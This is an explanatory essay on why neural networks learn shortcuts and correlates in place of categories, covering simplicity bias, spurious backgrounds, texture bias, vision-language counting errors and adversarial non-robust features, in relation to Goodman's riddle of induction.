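*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks can rely on the simplest feature even when other features predict the label better. The researchers built data in which several features predicted the label, and measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, a single cut on the simplest feature gave the right answer 95% of the time. Each of the other features predicted the label perfectly, but its two classes alternated in seven bands. The trained networks scored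 about 95%. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference. Yet the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature and trained them on the banded ones.

They found the same with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Neither combining the answers of several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples fixed the problem.

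Later work has put limits on this result. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one layer between input and output. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles and found that the highest-ranked features inside trained networks do pick up the photographs.

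Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation of when networks change from a simple feature to a complex one. They compare training to finding the rule that minimizes

(bits needed to describe the rule) + (bits needed to describe the data given the rule).

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the shortcut gives the shorter total description until there are about 3,100 examples. Without a shortcut, the only alternative to the complex rule is guessing, which takes a full bit per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter total after 1,000 examples. With 2,000 examples, this learner would ignore the complex rule if the shortcut were available, but use it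 otherwise. Shah and colleagues found this pattern. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on partly artificial data, and the networks changed features in the order it predicted.

On this account, more data will help only if it includes examples where the shortcut fails. If the shortcut gets every training example right, the complex rule corrects no mistakes and so never justifies its extra length, however many similar examples engineers add.

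*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends being suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve, a trivial solution probably relies on something superficial. The paper proposes training a small network first and treating its success as a sign that the data contain a shortcut. This is sensible, but it requires engineers to know in advance which problems are hard.

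### Simple in which language?

A more basic objection to explaining induction by simplicity is that the grue hypothesis is simpler for someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen".

Computer scientists usually define the complexity of a hypothesis h as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they have a partial answer. For any two general-purpose programming languages,

|K₁(h) − K₂(h)| ≤ c,

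where c depends on the languages but not on h. With enough data, learners that start from different languages will therefore reach the same predictions. However, as Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, points out, c can be as large as you like. For any finite body of data and any finite list of hypotheses that fit it, some language ranks those hypotheses in whatever order you choose. Nor is any language simplest in itself, since each one looks simplest when we describe the others in it.

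A trained network is in a better position than this suggests, because its architecture and encoding fix a language for it. Some functions are then, as a matter of fact, easier for that network to learn. But those functions also tend to hold in the world, and the objection shows that we can't explain this by calling them simple. Muhlstein's explanation is that designers' choices already reflect a great deal of learning by the designers, their culture and ultimately evolution. This resembles Quine's account of our innate sense of similarity and has the same limit.

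Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, looks for a standard of simplicity that doesn't depend on language. He starts from an extreme version of the objection that simplicity does depend on it. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold. We can then write the whole theory as "Ξ = 0", which is as short as a theory could be. Scorzato thinks the mistake is to suppose we could measure Ξ directly. He requires every theory to include a list of directly measurable quantities from which its users can define everything else they measure. A theory's complexity is then the length of its shortest formulation that preserves both its logical content and the precision of its measurements.

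His test for direct measurement is that the margin of error must form a single region without gaps or dents. A thermometer can read 20 °C give or take one degree, but no single reading means "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose someone measures the color of a green emerald at midnight as 2050 begins, using a clock that could be wrong by a minute. The result is one small box in terms of color and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if the measurement came just before midnight and bleen if it came just after. Grue therefore isn't directly measurable, and a theory that uses it must also mention colors and clocks.

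A speaker of the grue language could reply that whether a region is in one piece depends on how we draw the axes. Scorzato answers that anyone who measures grue directly must report one large box that covers both pieces, which makes the measurement less precise. This seems to me a real asymmetry between "green" and "grue", though it depends on accepting his rule about errors. He claims only to describe the standard that scientists use, not to solve Hume's problem by showing that emeralds will stay green.

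For neural networks, the proposal solves the easier half of the problem, which is ruling out artificial predicates. Cameras record brightness and color, so a rule like "grue" would be complicated for an image network. But a barometer needle and the digit in Shah's images are both easy to measure, so the proposal doesn't rule out ordinary correlates like these.

### How a network learns clusters of properties

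The experiments so far concern which rule a network learns for a single label. Natural kinds involve many properties that occur together, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how a simple network learns those. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output is a list of predicted properties. There is one layer in between, and the units only multiply and add, so the network computes

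predicted properties = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weights. Here is a slightly larger version of their example:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

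A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks any such table into a sum of patterns, which Saxe and colleagues call modes. Each mode has a set of weights for the items, a matching set for the properties, and a strength s, its singular value. The strength is greater when more items share more properties in the way the mode describes. This table has four modes:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s | Half learned at |
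|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.8 |
| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 4.1 |
| Bird or fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 6.9 |

The last column follows from the way training changes the weights. Let a be the strength with which the network currently expresses a mode. If the weights start out small, a grows according to

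da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ,

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor a appears because each layer learns only as fast as the other layer lets it: a change to W₁ has little effect on the output while W₂ is near zero, and vice versa. Growth is therefore slow at first, then sudden, and it levels off as a approaches s. Early on, a grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so stronger modes emerge sooner. The times in the table assume that τ is 1 and that every mode starts at one millionth. A network with a single layer of weights has no such feedback, and all its modes are half learned at the same moment, 0.69.

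The network thus separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. For a while, it gives "salmon flies" a score of nearly 0.5. The first two modes each contribute 0.25 to this score because salmon resemble canaries in other respects. The score falls to zero only when the bird-or-fish mode emerges. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones.

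They also calculated when a network can find a category in a large, noisy table. Suppose a category has K_o items and K_f characteristic features in a table of N_o items and N_f features. Each of those features occurs with probability p in the category's members and with a lower probability q elsewhere. The category's coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

The network doesn't learn a category if its coherence, C, is 1 or less, and above 1 it learns more coherent categories better. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the term in square brackets equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features then has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can find it. A category with 30 of each has a coherence of 0.71, and the network can't distinguish it from noise. The network learns which items belong together and which features matter at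 the same time, without being told either beforehand.

The theory also covers induction in Goodman's sense. Suppose the network learns that canaries have some new property, and adjusts only the weights leading to that property. It will then ascribe the property to another item j with strength

h_j · h_canary / ‖h_canary‖²,

where h is an item's representation in the middle layer. Items with similar representations get similar predictions, and what counts as similar changes during training:

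| Modes learned so far | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first two | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Early in training, the network extends the new property to everything. Later it extends the property mainly to other animals, and finally only weakly to the salmon. Quine held that induction needs a sense of similarity, and this network learns one from the table.

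These are proofs about a very simple type of network, but simulations of more realistic ones show the same progression from broad categories to narrow ones. Together they give good reason to expect networks to learn coherent clusters early, including the clusters that Boyd and Slater consider kinds, but no reason to think that a network learns why the properties cluster. Everything it learns depends on the table, which records only which properties each item has. If a gardener tied a red tag to each animal and a blue tag to each plant, the table would gain two rows, identical to "moves" and "has roots". The strength of the animal-or-plant mode would rise from √3 to √5, and the network would half learn it at 3.3 instead of 4.1. By this measure, the tags would make the category more coherent, and the network would learn them exactly as it learns roots. Saxe and colleagues list working out causal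 structure among the abilities that their model can't explain.

### Equal scores, different rules

Rules that score equally well on test examples may still disagree on other inputs, a problem that became widely known as underspecification after a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights all fit the same 64 inputs perfectly, yet they computed many different functions. Those experiments had only 128 possible inputs, so researchers could check every answer. For photographs or sentences, researchers can check only a sample and may miss differences on the rest.

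Comparing several trained networks will reveal some of these differences but not all. In Shah and colleagues' images, a rule that used only the digit would score about as well on ordinary test images as one that used both the digit and the vehicle. The two rules give different answers when someone pairs a 0 with a truck. Training more networks would not have exposed this difference, because they all relied on the digit.

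Two networks can give identical answers about everything they have learned and still extend new information differently. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with large starting weights can learn the same overall function but differ in which items they represent as similar. Suppose we take the network fully trained on the table of animals and plants, double the weights that carry the animal-or-plant mode into the middle layer, and halve the weights that carry it out. The changes cancel, so every prediction about the seven properties stays the same. But if both networks then learn that canaries have a new property, the original predicts it for salmon with strength 0.37 and for oaks with 0.14, while the altered one gives 0.65 and −0.37.

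## When do networks learn a correlate in place of the category?

If nearly all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass, a network can find cows by finding grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut. It gives right answers on the training examples and on new examples from the same source but fails in other conditions, so ordinary testing doesn't expose it.

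"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives an example with small images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. A fully connected network learned to sort by position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance once position was no longer correlated with shape. A convolutional network could not have learned this rule, because it applies the same weights at every position.

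People would sort the images by shape, which Geirhos and colleagues call the intended solution. They concede that what counts as intended depends on the observer. People's purposes therefore partly determine whether a rule counts as a "shortcut", but they don't affect whether the rule still works after a given change of conditions.

### How an easy correlate crowds out the category

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 950 of its 1,000 training photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. A rule that uses only the background is right about those 950 and wrong about the other 50. Suppose a rule based on the bird itself is right 90% of the time on any background, because some birds are small or half hidden. The table shows how the two rules compare as the proportions change.

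| Photographs with matching backgrounds | Background rule, all photographs | Background rule, mismatched photographs | Bird rule, all or mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 0% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 0% | 90% |

The background rule has higher average accuracy when more than 90% of the backgrounds match. An engineer who looked only at averages would prefer it, even though it is wrong about every duck on a lawn.

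Training tends to favor it too, for a reason that goes beyond the simplicity bias described earlier. The usual loss for one photograph is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Each photograph then pulls on the network's output with a strength of 1 − p, so photographs that the network already gets right with confidence hardly pull at all. An untrained network gives both answers a probability of about 0.5, and the average pull is 0.5. Backgrounds are easy to extract, so the network learns them early. Once it gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever type of bird the background suggests, the average pull is

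0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095,

which is less than a fifth of what it was. Half of this remaining pull comes from the 50 mismatched photographs, and a large network can get rid of that half by memorizing them. If every background matches, the pull shrinks toward zero as the network grows more confident, and almost nothing is left to make it learn about birds. Geirhos and colleagues similarly say that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

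Researchers often study this problem with Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The pasting matters because living near water is part of what makes a species a waterbird, so in nature the background is related to the category.

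Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of the Waterbirds image dataset with different proportions of birds on matching backgrounds (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land). They measured the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. This accuracy was 91.9% when half the training backgrounds matched, 73.8% when 95% did, and 38.4% when all of them did. Real networks thus use both the bird and the background, and they rely more on the background as it becomes a better predictor.

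### Animals in new places and X-rays from new hospitals

Ecologists face the same problem when they move a camera. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps, which take a photograph whenever heat or motion triggers them. Each trap stays in one place, so the background hardly changes between pictures. Algorithms trained on pictures from some locations generalized poorly to others. Lighting and viewing angles also differ between locations, so this result alone doesn't prove that the background caused the failures. Geirhos and colleagues give more direct examples: networks fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and a network may label a green hillside with no animals on it "a herd of grazing sheep".

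In medicine, a network can learn to recognize the hospital in place of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and tested them at hospitals they had not trained on. Geirhos and colleagues describe performance there as surprisingly low. The network had learned to identify almost perfectly where a scan came from, for instance from a metal token that appeared in one hospital's scans. This helped it a good deal in predicting the diagnosis, because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others.

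Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of scans, and pneumonia appears in 40% of the scans from A but only 2% of those from B. A rule ignores the lungs and rates every scan from A as more suspicious than every scan from B. If we randomly pick one scan with pneumonia and one without from the combined collection, the rule will rank them correctly about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it will score 50%, no better than chance. Like the barometer needle, the token is predictive without being a cause. It predicts pneumonia in the combined data, but moving it to another patient's scan wouldn't make that patient ill.

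Researchers can create such correlates by accident when they combine datasets. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, most published papers on detecting COVID-19 from X-rays took their comparison scans from a dataset of children aged one to five. If the COVID patients were adults, a network could separate the two groups by age alone.

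### Do image networks go by texture?

The best-known claim about shortcuts concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and other researchers reported that these networks recognize objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Their test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. If n_shape answers match the shape and n_texture answers match the texture, then

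shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

Kirichenko and colleagues report a shape bias of 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the texture nearly four times out of five.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion. It points out that the borrowed textures still contained colors and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

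Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 800 photographs from 16 categories to networks and to twenty people. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of its parts. They also smoothed away texture and removed color. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model that learned to match images from the web with their captions.

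| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance. But their comparison between texture and shape is weaker than it looks, because by their own measurements smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Even a network that relied equally on both would have done worse after the shuffle. The comparison with people is fairer because people saw the same altered images, and they did much better than the basic ResNet-50.

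In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) find further faults in the original test. The 88 people who tried to identify the shapes and textures agreed much less about the textures (0.29) than about the shapes (0.73), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shape bias is also a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. And the test counts only answers from its 16 categories. When networks could answer with any ImageNet category, on average they identified just 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. Most of their answers matched neither, so we can learn little from the test about how they recognize ordinary photographs.

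These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that image networks are inherently biased toward texture. They don't show that the networks recognize objects as people do, since the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when its local cues were out of place. Texture is also sometimes more than a correlate. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images depended on texture most. A field or a residential area has a typical texture but no typical outline.

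### Encoding a category without relying on it

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested their Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. All of them scored about 94% on the type of bird they classified less accurately. This included the network that had never seen a mismatched background in training and had scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. That network could recognize birds quite well, but the background often influenced its predictions more than the bird did.

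The last layer of such a network adds up the features that earlier layers have extracted. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes

score = 1 × bird + 2 × background,

and a positive score means "waterbird", then a duck on a lawn scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network calls it a landbird. Changing the second weight from 2 to 0 corrects the answer without changing anything the network has learned about ducks.

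Kirichenko and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by the original proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a dataset of celebrity faces where only 1% of the training images showed blond men, the same method raised the worst group's accuracy at judging hair color from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gain was smaller on a language task, in which the network had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and words like "never" were a misleading clue. The worst group's accuracy on that task rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

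Results from Kirichenko and colleagues change the interpretation of an experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which networks used a handwritten digit to classify images and ignored the vehicle next to it. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the vehicle from the network's internal activity almost as well as from a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, they could still recover the harder feature if it was an item of clothing or another digit, but much less well if it was a vehicle. So a network may fail to encode a category at all if a much simpler correlate always matches the label, but a few exceptions are often enough for it to encode both.

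These results call for some caution. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has many pictures of birds, so they may have learned to recognize birds before they saw the misleading backgrounds (though the networks trained on digits and vehicles had no such earlier training). The data also contain errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labeled as waterbirds are really landbirds. More importantly, someone has to know what the correlate is to build the balanced set, so the information about which of the network's features to trust came from the engineers.

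Learning to represent a category is therefore different from learning to use it in answers. A network's representations may distinguish members from non-members in every condition tested while its answers depend on something else. In that case, researchers who test only the answers will miss what the network has learned, and those who test only the representations will overestimate how well it will perform.

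### Shortcuts in large models

The experiments so far mostly used small networks and narrow tasks. Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, learn from up to billions of captioned pictures, but they still depend on backgrounds to some extent. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of 35 image models, removing the natural background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. When the object was removed instead, six representative models still correctly named the missing object 13.3% of the time. The models therefore relied mainly on the object and used the background as extra evidence.

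Networks do worse when the background is misleading. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a test on which CLIP models recognize animals well in their usual habitats but much less well against other backgrounds, such as grass for polar bears. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) used videos of a person doing one action in a setting typical of another. CLIP named the person's action 4.32% of the time and the action typical of the setting 15.07% of the time.

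Newer models make a similar mistake when they count. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of familiar things to give them the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. On average, 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, counted correctly in 91.6% of the original pictures but only 49.5% of the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an edited picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports an even larger drop for GPT-5, from 93.2% to 15.1%. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models averaged 2.12% accuracy when counting the legs of animals with one extra leg.

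These counting errors differ from mistaking grass for a cow, because a model that outputs "four" for the number of legs on a five-legged dog has recognized the dog and inferred a property that nearly all dogs have. Natural kinds are useful because they support such inferences. Relying on the inference instead of the picture is a mistake, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the category "dog".

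Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models often encode the extra parts but make too little use of them. In the 14 models with public weights, strengthening the influence of the relevant part of the image raised accuracy on edited pictures by 3.3 points. Warning the models that pictures might be altered added 4.3 points, and step-by-step reasoning, tested on four models, added 3.8. These gains are small next to a drop of 42 points, so the models may fail to encode much of what they need. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) offers a test of whether a model has the visual evidence but defaults to expectation, or lacks the ability.

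Models can also answer many questions about images without seeing the images. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. A small text-only model, trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat both the leading models and the average radiologist on the benchmark's held-out questions. Models can evidently infer many answers from the wording of the questions. This is a fault in the benchmarks, and it doesn't show that models ignore pictures when they have them.

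Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, come closer to testing that. They replaced the pictures in 40 medical questions so that a different answer became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. It must have used the pictures to some extent, since it often changed its answer correctly, but less reliably than its original score suggested. (The new pictures may also have been harder to interpret.)

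Language models also learn shortcuts. They can learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area, and *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that this association sometimes overrides the sentence's meaning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that leading models get some answers on science benchmarks through invalid shortcuts, and that their scores fall by varying amounts when researchers block the shortcuts.

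Networks don't always learn an available correlate. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents (models that can use tools) trained on a mixture of factual and mathematical questions. When the researchers added an irrelevant marker to some of the factual questions, the agents learned to run a web search whenever they saw it. On one set of math problems, the marker raised unnecessary searches by 39 points. A similar marker added to math questions had almost no effect on how often the agents ran code for ordinary factual questions. During training, the agents had improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at all at math. The markers may have had different effects because a network can learn a correlate only as part of a skill it is learning.

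### Human shortcuts and wider training data

Animals and people use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, despite their poor color vision, but were actually smelling the paint. People recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, and students pass exams by memorizing the textbook. Relying on correlates therefore doesn't show that a learner lacks the category, since by that standard people would lack most of their categories.

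This is a good reply to anyone who treats every use of context as a failure. A birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake is right to think of ducks, but will stop thinking of ducks after getting a clear view of a pigeon. People and networks differ most importantly in what they do when the correlate and the category conflict. Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's judgments much less than it affects networks'. In the counting experiment, people did almost as well on the edited pictures as on the originals, even with only a few seconds to look.

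More varied training data can narrow that difference. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models similar to CLIP. One task was to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could mislead the model. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size, or by amount of training data, matched their ranking on each test (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). For the last two tests, models are ranked by their accuracy on the group they did worst on.

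| | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Hair color, one misleading cue | Cars, two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but no better at resisting two misleading cues at once, whereas models trained on more data were somewhat better at both. How the data was selected also mattered. On the cars, models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of about the same size. Those averages cover models of different designs, but models trained on filtered data also tended to do better than others of the same design.

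Data help most if they contain cases where the correlate fails, as the small effect of the 50 mismatched birds suggests. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 types of misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. All 15 models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that models get wrong. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images with many of these cues, and its accuracy on types of cue it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Only about 25 types were left for that test, but the result suggests that a model can learn to rely less on context in general. The fine-tuning also reduced the model's overall performance by 14%. Context is good evidence in most photographs, so a model that learns to discount it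 will get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

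## Are predictive features that humans cannot recognize real properties or artifacts?

Neural networks use some features that people can see once someone points them out, such as a grassy background or a hospital's metal token, and others that mean nothing to people even on close inspection. Some of these unrecognizable features help networks classify new photographs, so they are projectible, at least in ordinary conditions. It is less clear whether they are properties of the things in the photographs or by-products of the way networks process images.

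### Changes too small to see

Researchers discovered these features through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them but people do not. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) gives the standard case, in which a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an imperceptible change to the pixels. To make such an image, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change below some limit.

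Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs and training sets, and these networks tend to give the same wrong label. Most researchers at first blamed this vulnerability on overfitting, meaning that the networks had picked up accidents of their particular training images, but that wouldn't explain why networks trained on different images make the same mistakes.

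An invented example shows how a feature can be both informative and invisible. Suppose each photograph consists of 3,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and each varies randomly by about 0.1. In photographs of deer, a fixed pattern makes some values 0.01 higher on average and the rest 0.01 lower. In photographs of horses, the pattern is reversed. A single value identifies the animal correctly only 54% of the time. But if a network averages all 3,000 values, counting the ones that are lower for deer as negative, the random variation shrinks to 0.1/√3,000, or about 0.002. The average is almost always positive for deer and negative for horses. An attacker who shifts every value in a deer photograph by 0.02 against the pattern will make this network classify it as a horse, and nobody will notice the change.

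Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define this combination of properties. Let y be +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the value of a feature in image x. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

and it is robust if this is still true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. In the example, the average is 0.01 before the attack and −0.01 afterwards, so the feature is useful but not robust.

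### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues then showed that real photographs contain useful features of this fragile type. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each training photograph, they picked a category at random and made tiny changes to the pixels until the network assigned the picture to that category. The changes were equivalent to moving each brightness value by about 1% of its range. They relabeled each picture with its new category, so a picture that people would call a cat might be labeled "ship". Finally, they trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs.

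The new labels look random to a person, so a network that learned only what people can see should have scored about 10%, but the actual network scored 63.3%.

In a harder version, each picture received the next category on the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer became a "dog". A network that went by the visible animal would then have labeled ordinary cats as deer and scored close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%. The researchers repeated both versions on nine groups of animals from ImageNet:

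| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward the next category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Their other experiment removed the fragile features. They first used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images with the correct labels, so that it can't rely on features that a small change would reverse. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in this robust network's last hidden layer. The adjusted pictures kept the features that the robust network used and little else. As a control, they built a similar set using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way. The attack sizes in the table measure the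 total change to an image, and 0.5 is the size used in the relabeling experiment.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures with robust features only | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Removing the fragile features made the network much harder to fool but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by about ten percentage points. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they use features that generalize. Ordinary training doesn't favor ears and tails over equally predictive patterns that people can't see.

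Critics soon narrowed this conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points that a network scored after training on randomly relabeled pictures. These traces are less likely to explain the results with shifted labels, because the robust features in those pictures pointed strongly to the wrong category. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and are useless for training new ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features are not the only cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recommends distinguishing attacks that exploit predictive features from those that don't. The experiments still show that at least some of the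 networks' strange answers depend on more than noise.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

Buckner uses these results to reopen Goodman's riddle. Fragile features are projectible but not natural in Quine's sense, since people's innate sense of similarity doesn't register them. Quine's appeal to natural selection gives people some reason to trust that sense, but it doesn't show that a different one would do worse. Quine also expected science to outgrow the innate sense. Buckner therefore thinks a pragmatist in Quine's tradition should welcome the new features if they lead to better prediction and control.

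Buckner uses protein folding as an example of where this could matter in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades scientists could predict these shapes only roughly. In 2018, the first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold network beat the best earlier models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later research suggested that networks may succeed at such tasks by finding complex patterns spread over the whole molecule. Buckner supposes, for the sake of argument, that these patterns resemble the fragile features in photographs, and asks whether biologists should rely on them.

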